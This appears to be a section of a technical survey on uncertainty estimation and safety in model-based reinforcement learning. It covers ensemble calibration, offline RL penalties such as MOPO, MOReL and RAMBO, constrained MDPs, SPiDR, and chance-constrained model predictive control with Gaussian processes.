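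Averaging also requires choosing how long each simulated future keeps the same model. PETS can switch networks at random at every step or keep one network throughout. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that these generally give different results. If the new coin's bias were redrawn at every toss instead of staying fixed, the standard deviation over 100 tosses would be 5 heads instead of 29. PILCO treats model uncertainty much like noise that is independent at each step, which can understate that uncertainty. However, Deisenroth and Rasmussen note that PILCO's normal approximation tends to overstate the spread of predictions, and that the predictions were usually not overconfident in simulation. In the PETS experiments, how futures were simulated mattered less than the type of model.

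### Models that agree and are wrong

Networks with the same architecture and training data can make the same mistake. If all the data come from hard floors, five networks may all predict that a foot will stop at the surface of a carpet. Their disagreement is then small even though their error is large. Suppose that, in the example with 100 plans, 80% of the error variance is shared by all five models. Averaging their predictions then lowers the highest predicted return only from 10 to 9.6, and the typical error of the average is about twice the disagreement between the models.

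An uncertainty estimate can be higher where errors are larger and still be badly calibrated, meaning that its size does not match the size of the errors. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) found this in a published model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The uncertainty estimate was the disagreement between the model's five output heads, which share a network. For predictions 100 steps (two seconds) ahead, it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated normal distribution.

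Part of the correlation arises because both error and disagreement grow as the model predicts further ahead. When the recording and number of steps were held fixed, the correlation was 0.42. An earlier report on the same model, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), found that disagreement was almost unrelated to how difficult each recording was, so differences in difficulty do not explain the correlation.

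Singh traced the poor calibration partly to the heads sharing most of their weights, which limits how much their predictions can differ. Five separately trained models were twice as well calibrated, though still far too confident. The software also fed the average prediction back into every head after each step, which kept their differences from building up. When each head continued from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%.

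The variance that each head predicted for its own output was no help, because of the loss used in training. For a true outcome $y$, the expected loss was

$$(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

This is lowest when $\sigma$ is zero, however noisy the data are.

Rescaling can correct part of the problem. To cover 68% of outcomes, the disagreement had to be multiplied by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps, so checking only one step ahead would have understated the overconfidence. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each number of steps, which brought coverage to within ten percentage points of the target. At 100 steps, however, two standard deviations covered 84% of outcomes instead of 95%, so large errors remained more common than predicted. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) similarly uses held-out data to rescale disagreement between estimates of a state's value, but it applies one scale to all states,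 so it cannot guarantee accuracy in any particular state.

Singh's recordings all show the same gait on flat ground. Other tests suggest that even the ranking can fail under a larger shift. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, examined five models that predict image features of a simulated running robot. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the error for actions typical of a trained policy, but only 0.03 for random actions, where it gave almost no information about where the models were wrong.

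Vakalis also tried combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. The combined formula slightly improved the ranking for these five models but slightly worsened it for two other types of model. Disagreement alone was still informative for those two types, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.42 over a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

Disagreement can even fall as the error grows. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied models of the type used in Dreamer, a family of algorithms that learn from images and predict future states in a compressed form. When predictions started from unfamiliar states in four simulated tasks, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen for familiar states, while the predicted body positions drifted further from the true ones. The predictions appear to drift towards situations common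 in the training data, where the networks agree. Those situations often have high rewards, and the models systematically overestimated the reward. For comparison, an ensemble that predicted physical states directly also became unstable on unfamiliar inputs, but its disagreement stayed high, so the failure was at least visible.

Making the networks in an ensemble more diverse does not guarantee that their disagreement will reveal unfamiliar data. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) creates an ensemble from one trained network by randomly changing one layer and refitting the next, so that predictions on familiar data stay nearly the same. Predictions on unfamiliar data can differ, but if the random change affects an unfamiliar input much as it affects the familiar data, the refitted layer largely cancels the change there too, and disagreement stays low.

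A model can predict a collision correctly and with little uncertainty, so even an accurate estimate of model error does not measure danger. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) reports a correlation below 0.15 between model uncertainty and closeness to a collision in a simulated navigation task.

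## Penalising uncertainty in learned models

Model exploitation is especially harmful in offline reinforcement learning. The agent cannot check a prediction of high reward against the real environment, so further training only makes the policy exploit the model's errors more.

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies for four simulated robots inside learned models without any safeguard. The policies improved at first, but on three of the robots their performance outside the learned models often dropped quickly after a few hundred rounds of training.

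An agent that only copied the recorded actions would avoid the problem, but it could hardly improve on them. An uncertainty penalty is a compromise that lets the agent depart from the data where the predicted gain exceeds the penalty for the model's estimated error.

### A lower bound on the real return

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, showed how large the penalty must be for the penalised return to be a safe estimate. Their proof imagines running a policy $\pi$ in the learned model for $j$ steps and then switching to the real environment. With $j = 0$ this gives the real return, and as $j$ grows it approaches the model's return. Raising $j$ by one changes a single transition, so the whole gap is a sum of one-step errors:

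$$J_{\text{model}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t+1}\, G(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \text{model}}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \text{real}}[V(s')]$$

Here $V$ is the policy's value in the real environment, and $G$ is the amount by which the model overrates the next state. Nobody can compute $G$, because $V$ is unknown. But suppose that $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the model's error in its next-state probabilities, and that an error of one unit can change the expected value by at most $c$. Then $G$ is at most $c\,u(s,a)$, and

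$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \lambda = \gamma c$$

An ordinary learning algorithm can maximise the right-hand side, since only the reward has changed. Let $\hat{\pi}$ be the policy with the best penalised return. Yu and colleagues proved that

$$J_{\text{real}}(\hat{\pi}) \ge \max_{\pi}\big[J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big]$$

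where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along the policy's path in the model. The factor of 2 arises because the model may underrate a policy by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the penalty then takes off the same amount again. The policy that collected the data should have a small $\epsilon_u$, so the learned policy should do at least about as well.

The theoretical weight $\lambda$ is very cautious. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, $\lambda$ is 99, so the penalty subtracts 0.99 from each reward when the model misplaces 1% of the next-state probability. The robot with a 1% chance of a permanent fall at every step has a real return of about 50, but the lower bound on that return is 1 if its model omits the fall.

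The bound also requires $u$ to be large enough for every state and action, including those absent from the data, which cannot be confirmed from any dataset. Yu and colleagues had no such estimate, so their practical method trains an ensemble of networks and uses the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. This quantity is meant to represent noise, not a lack of data, and they acknowledge that it comes with no guarantee. They also chose $\lambda$ by trial and error.

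The penalty still helped when the task required leaving the data. In one test, the data showed a simulated robot running and the new task rewarded jumping. In another, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees instead of straight ahead:

| Penalty | Return for jumping | Return for running at an angle |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement between networks | 3,577 | 2,256 |
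| The model's true error | 3,819 | Not available |
| None | −981 | 19 |

The size of the penalty's benefit for jumping is uncertain, because the result without a penalty varied enormously between runs and a closely related algorithm without a penalty averaged 2,971. On a dataset where the task had not changed, the penalty made no difference to the average return. The robot could also depart only so far from its data. It still did fairly well at 45 degrees, but its average return was negative at 90 degrees.

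### Ending the episode or changing the model

MOReL uses a fixed cutoff, whereas MOPO uses a penalty that grows with the model's estimated uncertainty. MOReL classes a state-action pair as known if the model's error is below a limit, and as unknown otherwise. An agent that takes an unknown action in the model enters a halting state, which it can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks and classed an action as unknown if any two predictions differed by more than a threshold.

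With unlimited data and perfect planning, the learned policy's loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

where rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and $T$ is the number of steps before the best policy first does something unknown. If $R_{\max}$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the bound is 73 when that happens after 100 steps and 1.3 when it happens after 500. Kidambi and colleagues also proved that no offline method can do much better in the worst case. If the best behaviour soon leaves the data, the data cannot show how to achieve it.

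Yu and colleagues argue that a sliding penalty has the advantage of letting an agent cross a short uncertain stretch and return to familiar ground. The reward given in the halting state also matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version where this reward is zero. This deters an agent only if it would otherwise earn more than zero. In a task where every step gives a negative reward, halting would be attractive.

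Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, avoided estimating uncertainty altogether. They adapted adversarial training so that the learned model itself is the adversary. Their method alternates between improving the policy in the current model and adjusting the model to minimise

$$\beta\,J_{\text{model}}(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\log \hat{p}(s', r \mid s, a)\big]$$

The first term makes the model pessimistic about the current policy, and the second keeps it accurate on recorded steps. The first has the most influence where no recorded data constrains the model. The weight $\beta$ was either 0.0003 or zero.

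Rigter and colleagues tested this on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Across 12 datasets from simulated running, hopping and walking robots, the average score was 68.9 with adversarial training and 57.9 without it, but on some datasets an adversarial weight of zero worked best. On six maze tasks, RAMBO averaged 11, while the best model-free method averaged 63. Rigter and colleagues suggest that policies trained in learned models may be too aggressive and run into walls.

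### A penalty as a price on the worst case

MOPO's penalty closely resembles the penalty for a small total variation set, which is the radius times the spread between the best and worst next states. MOPO uses $u(s,a)$ as the radius, so the set is wide where the model is unreliable, and it replaces the actual spread with the largest possible spread. With the theoretical weight, MOPO's score is therefore never above the worst case over the set.

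When a designer chooses the weight by hand, a soft robust problem is a better description. Nature may choose any model, but pays a price for moving away from the nominal one. With a price of $\kappa$ per unit of chi-squared distance, the result is a penalty on the variance:

$$\min_{p}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{p}[v] + \kappa\,\chi^2(p, p_0)\big\} = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[v] - \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}(v)}{4\kappa}$$

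This is exact as long as $\kappa$ is high enough that no probability reaches zero. In the three-gait example with $\kappa = 9$, nature raises the share of slippery floors from 10% to 20% against the fast gait, but only to 12.5% against the medium gait, because slipping reduces its return less. The fast gait scores 7 and the medium gait 7.4. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) extends this link to whole decision problems, proving that soft robustness is equivalent to a form of risk aversion. RAMBO is also a soft robust method. Rigter and colleagues start from a strict limit on how far the model may move from the data, then replace it with a fixed weight.

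The weight can decide everything. Suppose the robot has one model of each floor, and gives 90% of the weight to the grippy one. The models' predictions differ by 20 for the fast gait, 5 for the medium gait and 0 for the slow gait. The designer subtracts this difference, times a penalty weight, from the average:

| Gait | Score with weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 | 6 | −12 |
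| Medium | 7.5 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Slow | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The robot uses the fast gait when the weight is 0, the medium gait when it is 0.1 and the slow gait when it is 1. It uses the medium gait for any weight between 0.033 and 0.5.

A weight of 0.1 has the same effect as moving 10 percentage points of probability from grippy floors to slippery ones. A weight of 1 would require 110% of floors to be slippery, and it gives the medium gait a score of 2.5, lower than its return on either floor.

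Disagreement also lowers an action's score when the unlikely possibility is a good one. The spiked shoes from the earlier example give a reward of 2 on grippy floors and 9 on slippery ones, with an average of 2.7. With a weight of 0.5, their score is −0.8, even though the reward is never below 2.

### Choosing the weight without trying the policy

The model's accuracy can be measured on the recorded steps, but the penalty matters most for actions missing from the dataset. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) describes the two extremes of the penalty weight. With a weight of zero, the agent relies on the model completely, while with an infinite weight it ignores the reward and stays near the data, which amounts to imitation if the data come from an expert.

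To choose a penalty weight between these extremes, researchers have often used information that a real offline designer would not have. Yu and colleagues tried several weights, mostly 1 and 5, with model predictions of one or five steps, and reported the combination that performed best in the actual task. Rigter and colleagues did the same with three combinations. They also tested a selection rule that needs no trials in the task, based on the size and stability of the value estimates during training. With this rule, their average score over the 12 datasets fell from 68.9 to 65.5. The drop was modest, but the rule only had to choose among three already sensible options.

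Published results for a single method can differ more than results for rival methods. On D4RL's 12 locomotion datasets, MOPO averages 34 in Rigter and colleagues' comparison and 70 in a later one by Ni and colleagues. Settings and implementations probably explain much of the difference.

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined the choice of penalty separately. They trained policies without a penalty and selected the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed each predicted step in the true simulator and measured the rank correlation between the penalty and the model's error:

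| Penalty | Running robot | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation (noise and disagreement) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest disagreement between two networks (MOReL) | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the networks' log-likelihoods | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| KL distance between one network and the others | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The two weakest penalties came from other settings, one from learning with images and one from online learning with much less data. The other three performed similarly to one another. For the running robot, all three did worse here than on recordings from other policies, where their correlations were about 0.8. Errors that a policy has learned to exploit seem harder to detect than errors on data that are merely unfamiliar.

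Predicted noise works as a penalty for missing data because these simulated robots move almost deterministically. A network that predicts a lot of noise therefore probably fits poorly. In an environment with real randomness, the same penalty would also keep a robot away from an unpredictable floor, even if it had crossed that floor thousands of times.

Lu and colleagues found that combining much longer predictions with larger penalties usually improved performance. The benefit of longer predictions was unexpected because model errors build up with every step. Keeping one setting at the same value in every environment gave a 43% gain over an earlier method whose settings were chosen by a search.

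### Failure with a perfect model

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true simulator and left everything else unchanged. There was then no model error to penalise, so every uncertainty penalty became zero. The methods still failed completely on most of the datasets, so model error was not the only problem.

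The cause was the length of the rollouts, the sequences of steps that the agent takes in the model. To limit the build-up of errors, methods such as MOPO start each rollout from a recorded state and stop after a few steps, often five. Some states can be reached from the data in exactly five steps but never in fewer, whatever the policy does. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. They cause trouble as follows:

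1. A rollout ends in an edge-of-reach state.
2. The algorithm updates the value of the state before it, using the reward plus the estimated value of the final state.
3. No rollout ever continues from the final state, so nothing corrects its estimated value.
4. If that estimate is too high, the policy learns to go there, and the overestimate spreads to earlier states.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 100 at the end of a five-step rollout adds about 95 to the value of the first state. Because one network estimates all the values, raising those of earlier states can also raise that of the final state, and the estimates can then grow without limit.

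The recorded rewards support this explanation. On a D4RL dataset for a two-legged walker, the value estimates grew exponentially. Rewards would have had to be around $10^8$ to produce such values, but those in the rollouts stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones. Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties mainly helped by accident, by making the edge-of-reach states less attractive. As models improve, the penalties shrink and that protection disappears. Their own method applies pessimism to the value estimates rather than to the model, and still works when the true simulator replaces the learned model.

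This result means that a benefit from a penalty does not by itself show that model error was the problem. The result is consistent with MOPO's bound, which assumes that the algorithm finds the best policy for full-length rollouts. It also does not rule out model exploitation in general, since a perfect model has no errors to exploit.

### Long rollouts and no penalty

Unlike most offline methods, Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, uses long rollouts and no uncertainty penalty. It trains 100 models and draws one at random for each rollout. The policy has a memory and maximises its average return over the models, so it can learn to infer which model resembles its environment. In their two-option test, a strongly penalised agent always chose the option that appeared in the data, while NEUBAY tried the other option briefly and kept choosing it if it gave more reward.

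Long rollouts reduce the influence of the uncorrected value estimate at the end. An overestimate of 100 there adds 95 to the first state's value after five steps, but less than 1 after 500. NEUBAY ends a rollout only when the models disagree more than anywhere in the dataset. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task. When Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data instead of the maximum, the average score over the 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

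With the long rollouts, NEUBAY came close to the best conservative methods on some benchmarks but not on others:

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (narrower data) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, though only three of those gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies and 5 of 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderate variety, but only 3 of 15 with medium-quality behaviour and little variety. Staying close to the data sacrifices a lot of performance when the behaviour in them is poor. When the behaviour is reasonable but narrow, departing from it risks more, and the data give less evidence about the alternatives.

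Defenders of penalties can point out that a conservative method had the best average on all four benchmarks, and that adding a penalty to NEUBAY raised its score on one dataset for the hopping robot from 54.2 to 105.8. A weak penalty made almost no difference to NEUBAY's locomotion average, but a strong one lowered it to 57.4, and in the mazes even a weak one nearly eliminated success. These results favour a well-chosen weight over no penalty, but Ni and colleagues also tuned their settings on performance in the true environment.

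NEUBAY also accounts for uncertainty, by no longer using a model where the ensemble's predictions differ too much. It then uses the estimated value of the last state, whereas MOReL uses a large negative reward.

More fundamentally, these benchmarks score average return, and a fall has no effect on a simulated robot beyond the current episode. An agent that tries unfamiliar actions to learn about them does well on average if it can recover from mistakes. If trying an unfamiliar gait can break the robot, a designer may reasonably accept a lower average return to avoid that risk.

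### Calibrating the penalty

One difficulty with a fixed weight is that a disagreement of 0.5 may be large in one task and trivial in another. UNIQ, by Upadhyay, addresses this with conformal calibration, which uses held-out data to set a threshold that a chosen share of new cases should stay below. It has no learned model of the environment, and applies caution to value estimates instead:

1. Set aside part of the dataset.
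2. For each step in that part, measure the difference between a state's estimated value and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
3. Find the threshold that covers a chosen share of these differences, for example 90%.
4. Divide the ensemble's disagreement about each state by the threshold, and be more cautious where the result is high.

UNIQ averaged 85.2 over nine D4RL datasets. The method it builds on, which applies the same degree of caution everywhere, averaged 81.6, and a method with a much larger ensemble reached 92.9.

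Calibration did not remove the need to choose a weight. UNIQ also subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from its value estimates, and Upadhyay had to set that multiple separately for different tasks. In single runs, raising the multiple from zero to 1 lowered the score from 82.5 to 77.4 on a walking dataset and from 58.1 to 13.7 on a hopping one. The hopping result is unreliable, since the full method scored 59.3 there in a single run but averaged 101.6 over three. Still, the same multiple apparently did much more harm on one dataset than on the other.

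### Leaving the choice until deployment

The best weight may also depend on what the agent encounters after deployment. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares four policies trained on the same data, ranging from one that maximised the model's predicted return to one that minimised uncertainty. The policies could continue to learn after deployment. The most pessimistic policy earned the highest return when the task was the same as in the data, but the most optimistic one did when the dynamics and rewards had changed. The same reversal occurred in four other settings with different tasks and data quality. Tuning on the original data therefore could not have identified the right weight for both cases.

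The paper's method, HiP3, therefore trains a pool of policies, each with a different balance between predicted return and uncertainty. During deployment, a selection algorithm picks a policy based on the current state, observes the reward, and continues to train that policy. HiP3 performed best on average in the paper's comparison, on both unchanged and changed tasks.

Training one policy for each of several penalty weights might not produce the same pool. Suppose the robot had a fourth gait that averages 6, with predictions that differ by 3. A designer might reasonably want this gait, because it has a higher average than the slow gait and less uncertainty than the medium one. But it beats the slow gait only at weights below 0.33 and the medium gait only at weights above 0.75, so it is not the best gait at any weight. HiP3 can find such compromises because it instead sets a target ratio between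 the two objectives for each policy.

Choosing a policy during deployment requires trying policies in the real environment, which purely offline learning rules out. Some policies in the pool are optimistic about regions the data do not cover, so the trials can include the mistakes that a penalty is meant to prevent.

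## Keeping to safety limits when the model may be wrong

An uncertainty penalty lowers the score of a risky action, but a large enough reward can still outweigh it. Some requirements should hold regardless of the reward. For example, a robot arm has to stay clear of a person, no matter how much time a shorter path would save.

### Budgets for cost

A constrained MDP separates the two aims by giving every step a cost $c$ as well as a reward. The agent maximises its return while keeping its expected total cost within a budget $d$:

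$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Suppose the robot with three gaits may fall in at most 2% of crossings. On slippery floors, it falls in half of crossings with the fast gait, a tenth with the medium gait and none with the slow gait. It never falls on grippy floors. If 10% of floors are slippery, the overall fall rates are 5%, 1% and 0%. The fast gait has an average return of 8 but exceeds the limit. The best policy within the limit uses the fast gait for a quarter of crossings and the medium gait for the rest, which gives an average return of 7.625 and a fall rate of exactly 2%.

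A penalty of 12.5 per fall would make the fast and medium gaits equally good, but the designer would have to work out that number. With a budget, the designer sets the acceptable fall rate and the algorithm finds the penalty. A common method raises the penalty while the policy's fall rate is over budget and lowers it while the rate is under.

The budget limits the average fall rate, so a robot can meet it and still fall. In a building where every floor is slippery, the policy above falls in 20% of crossings. The policy also has no margin for error. If 11% of floors are slippery instead of 10%, its fall rate is 2.2%, which exceeds the budget.

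### Close simulators and a broken limit

This lack of slack is behind a counterexample to domain randomisation by As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*. An agent makes one choice between two actions and then ends up permanently in one of two states. The first state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the second gives neither. The actions differ only in the probability of reaching the first state:

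| Action | Probability in every simulator | Probability in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | $1/2 + \varepsilon$ | $1/2 + 2\varepsilon$ |
| Careful | $1/2$ | $1/2 + \varepsilon$ |

The budget equals the bold action's cost in simulation, which is 50.49 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Training selects the bold action because it has the higher return and is just within budget. In reality, its cost is 51.48, while the careful action's cost would have been exactly 50.49.

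All the simulators here are identical, so drawing more of them or changing the training distribution makes no difference. Making $\varepsilon$ smaller brings them arbitrarily close to reality, but the bold action still exceeds the budget.

All three premises of the argument for domain randomisation hold in this example, if resembling a training environment means being close to one. The argument fails where it infers "safe in reality" from "close to reality". A small error in the model changes the return only slightly, which is usually tolerable, but it can move a policy from just inside a safety limit to just outside it.

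The excess also shrinks as $\varepsilon$ decreases. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ it is about 0.1 on a budget of 49.6, which might not matter in practice. The example shows that staying strictly within the limit is not guaranteed, though a suitable safety margin would fix this.

### A penalty on cost

SPiDR, short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization", adds such a margin to the cost. It starts from an upper bound on the real cost:

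$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \gamma L\, W_{\xi}(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $W_\xi$ is the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions of simulator $\xi$ and reality, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. The constant $L$ limits how much the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states. A policy that keeps the right-hand side within budget is safe in reality.

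Nobody can compute $W_\xi$ without data from the real system, so SPiDR estimates it from the simulators:

1. Draw environment parameters and run the policy, as in ordinary domain randomisation.
2. At each step, give the same state and action to $n$ other randomly drawn simulators.
3. Add up the variances of their predicted next states to get a measure of disagreement, $v(s,a)$.
4. Replace the cost $c$ by $c + \lambda v$ and train with any algorithm for constrained MDPs.

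The method resembles those that penalise rewards when learning from offline data, but it raises the safety cost instead of lowering the reward. In three simulated tasks, eight simulators per step were enough to stay within the safety limit, and using up to 32 lengthened training only slightly.

The guarantee holds if $\lambda v$ is at least as large as the true error term everywhere and some policy meets the penalised budget. To justify using $v$, the proof assumes a bounded state space, predictions that always have some spread, and a KL distance of at most $\varepsilon$ between reality and the average simulator. The last assumption excludes anything that no simulator can produce, such as the thick carpet. Even under these assumptions, the proven bound on the error includes a term proportional to $\varepsilon$ that does not shrink as the number of simulators grows.

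In the counterexample, the result depends heavily on the weight, and the simulators provide no way to determine the right value. They are identical, so $v$ is positive only because the next state is random. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a weight of 3.96 leaves the careful action as the only choice within budget. With a smaller weight, training still sometimes uses the bold action, and with a larger one, no policy meets the budget.

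As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. The car had to reach a goal, with a cost for hitting obstacles that increased with its speed. The Go1 followed walking commands, with a cost whenever a joint came too close to the end of its range. Over five trials per policy with the car and ten with the Go1, SPiDR kept the average cost within the safety limit on both robots. Policies from ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but went far over it on the real robots. SPiDR's caution did not reduce the car's reward, because the less cautious policies often overshot the goal.

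Two simpler remedies failed. In a simulated version of the car task, ordinary domain randomisation still exceeded its budget when the range of a throttle parameter was widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The test simulator included tyre forces that the training simulator lacked and that no throttle value can represent. On the real car, a smaller training budget reduced the cost but not by enough, and with a budget of zero the algorithm found no policy that met it. A smaller budget also imposes the same total caution regardless of where the model is doubtful, whereas SPiDR's penalty is highest where small differences between simulators matter most, such as when a balancing pole is nearly upright.

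The researchers chose $\lambda$ partly on the real robots, starting with a large value and lowering it until the measured cost came close to the budget. The first deployment is therefore safe only if the initial guess is large enough, and the later adjustments remove most of the safety margin between the cost and the budget.

### Margins around a plan

During training, SPiDR fixes how cautious the policy will be. A controller can also calculate a safety margin while the robot is running, from the current state and the latest uncertainty estimate. Model predictive control replans after every action, as in PETS. For safety, each plan must also keep quantities such as position, speed and motor force within limits.

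A chance constraint requires the plan to stay within a limit with at least a given probability. Suppose a robot must not go beyond 1.0 m, and its position differs from the prediction by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. For 95% confidence on one side, the margin is 1.645 standard deviations:

$$\text{planned position} \le 1.0 - 1.645 \times 0.05 \approx 0.92 \text{ m}$$

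The 95% probability applies to a single step. If the robot stays at this boundary for 30 steps with independent errors, it has a 21% chance of never crossing the limit. To be 95% sure of staying within the limit for all 30 steps, the designer can divide the permitted 5% risk equally among them, which lowers the planned position to about 0.85 m.

Errors can also build up. If each step adds an independent error of 0.05 m and nothing corrects it, the standard deviation after 30 steps is 0.27 m, and the plan can go no further than 0.55 m. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger, 2017) shows how to limit this growth by including feedback in the prediction. If the robot corrects half of its deviation at every step, the standard deviation never exceeds 0.058 m and the plan can reach 0.90 m.

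Tube methods use the same feedback but assume a hard bound on the error instead of a probability distribution. If feedback halves the deviation at each step and the new error is at most 0.1 m, the robot always stays within 0.2 m of its plan, a range called the tube. A plan that stays below 0.8 m then keeps the robot below 1.0 m, provided the bound is correct.

The choice between worst-case planning and chance constraints depends on what the designer knows about the model's errors. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) write in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* that planning for the worst case can be overly conservative, and that assuming bounded noise can be too restrictive. Chance constraints allow for unbounded errors but accept some violations of the safety limits.

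### Gaussian processes on vehicles

In vehicle control, a Gaussian process usually learns only the difference between a simple physical model and the recorded motion. Its average prediction corrects the model, and its variance sets the safety margin. The controller stays further from the limits where it has little data and moves closer as data accumulate.

Hewing and colleagues used this method to race miniature cars, replanning every 20 milliseconds. Over 20 laps with the physical model alone, a car averaged 10.32 seconds per lap and had several small collisions with the track boundaries. After learning from 325 data points, it averaged 9.61 seconds and drove more consistently. The average prediction error fell by more than half, which explains part of the gain.

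Lahr, Näf and colleagues (2024), in *L4acados*, ran a simulated comparison that helps to separate caution from accuracy. Each controller drove a miniature car for 100 seconds:

| Model used for planning | Laps | Left the track |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 20.3 | No |
| Inaccurate physical model | 20.4 | Yes |
| Same model with a Gaussian process, no data | 15.7 | No |
| Same, up to 100 points collected while driving | 17.2 | No |
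| Same, 400 points | 19.4 | No |

With no data, the Gaussian process adds uncertainty but does not correct the predictions. Caution alone therefore kept the car on the track, but the car completed nearly a quarter fewer laps. Once the Gaussian process had data, the car regained most of the lost laps.

The method also worked on a full-size research vehicle making a double lane change at 30 km/h. With the physical model alone, the vehicle followed the path poorly and steered roughly. Lahr and colleagues then added a Gaussian process with 136 data points and required 95% confidence of staying within the path's boundaries. The vehicle then followed the path accurately, and each plan took 8.2 of the available 20 milliseconds on a laptop. A newer paper, *Real-time Gaussian Process based Approximate Model Predictive Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), trains a Gaussian process to imitate the predictive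 controller. This made control of a small vehicle more than five times faster, but does not yet use the Gaussian process's uncertainty for safety.

These systems are less safe than their probability levels imply. To make the racing controller less conservative, Hewing and colleagues used a margin that covers as little as 39% of a two-dimensional normal distribution, and applied it to only the first 20 of 30 planned steps. Most such controllers also treat errors at successive steps as independent, which makes the margin too small if the same error recurs. Ten independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, have a combined standard deviation of 0.16 m, but a 0.05 m error repeated ten times adds up to 0.5 m.

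A stronger guarantee starts with a region that contains the whole unknown function with, say, 95% probability. A controller that is safe for every function in this region stays within its limits for the entire run with at least that probability. But Scampicchio and colleagues note that the region's size depends on constants that are usually unknown, so designers often choose the size by judgement.

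### When no plan is left

Margins can become so wide that no plan satisfies them. Suppose a robot must stay within 0.3 m of the centre of a corridor. With independent errors of 0.05 m per step and no feedback, the 95% margin on each side exceeds 0.3 m from the tenth step. The controller therefore cannot find a valid 30-step plan, even when the robot starts at the centre.

Designers often use soft constraints, which let a plan cross the limit but penalise it heavily for doing so. The controller can then always find a plan, but the limit is no longer strictly enforced. Hewing and colleagues make a different compromise. They drop the margins for the last ten steps of the plan, since later replanning may correct a plan that is too optimistic about the distant future.

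A more careful design ensures recursive feasibility, which means that if a valid plan exists now, one will still exist at the next step. One way to do this is to take an action only if a backup controller could still bring the robot safely to rest afterwards. Learning during operation complicates this, because new data may widen the estimated uncertainty and invalidate a previously valid plan.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

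All these margins depend on an uncertainty estimate that may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. A separate monitor can compare the robot's measurements with what is expected and trigger a fallback when they differ too much. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for humanoid robots that learns from simulation what normal movement looks like, checks the real robot 50 times a second and indicates which measurements are abnormal.

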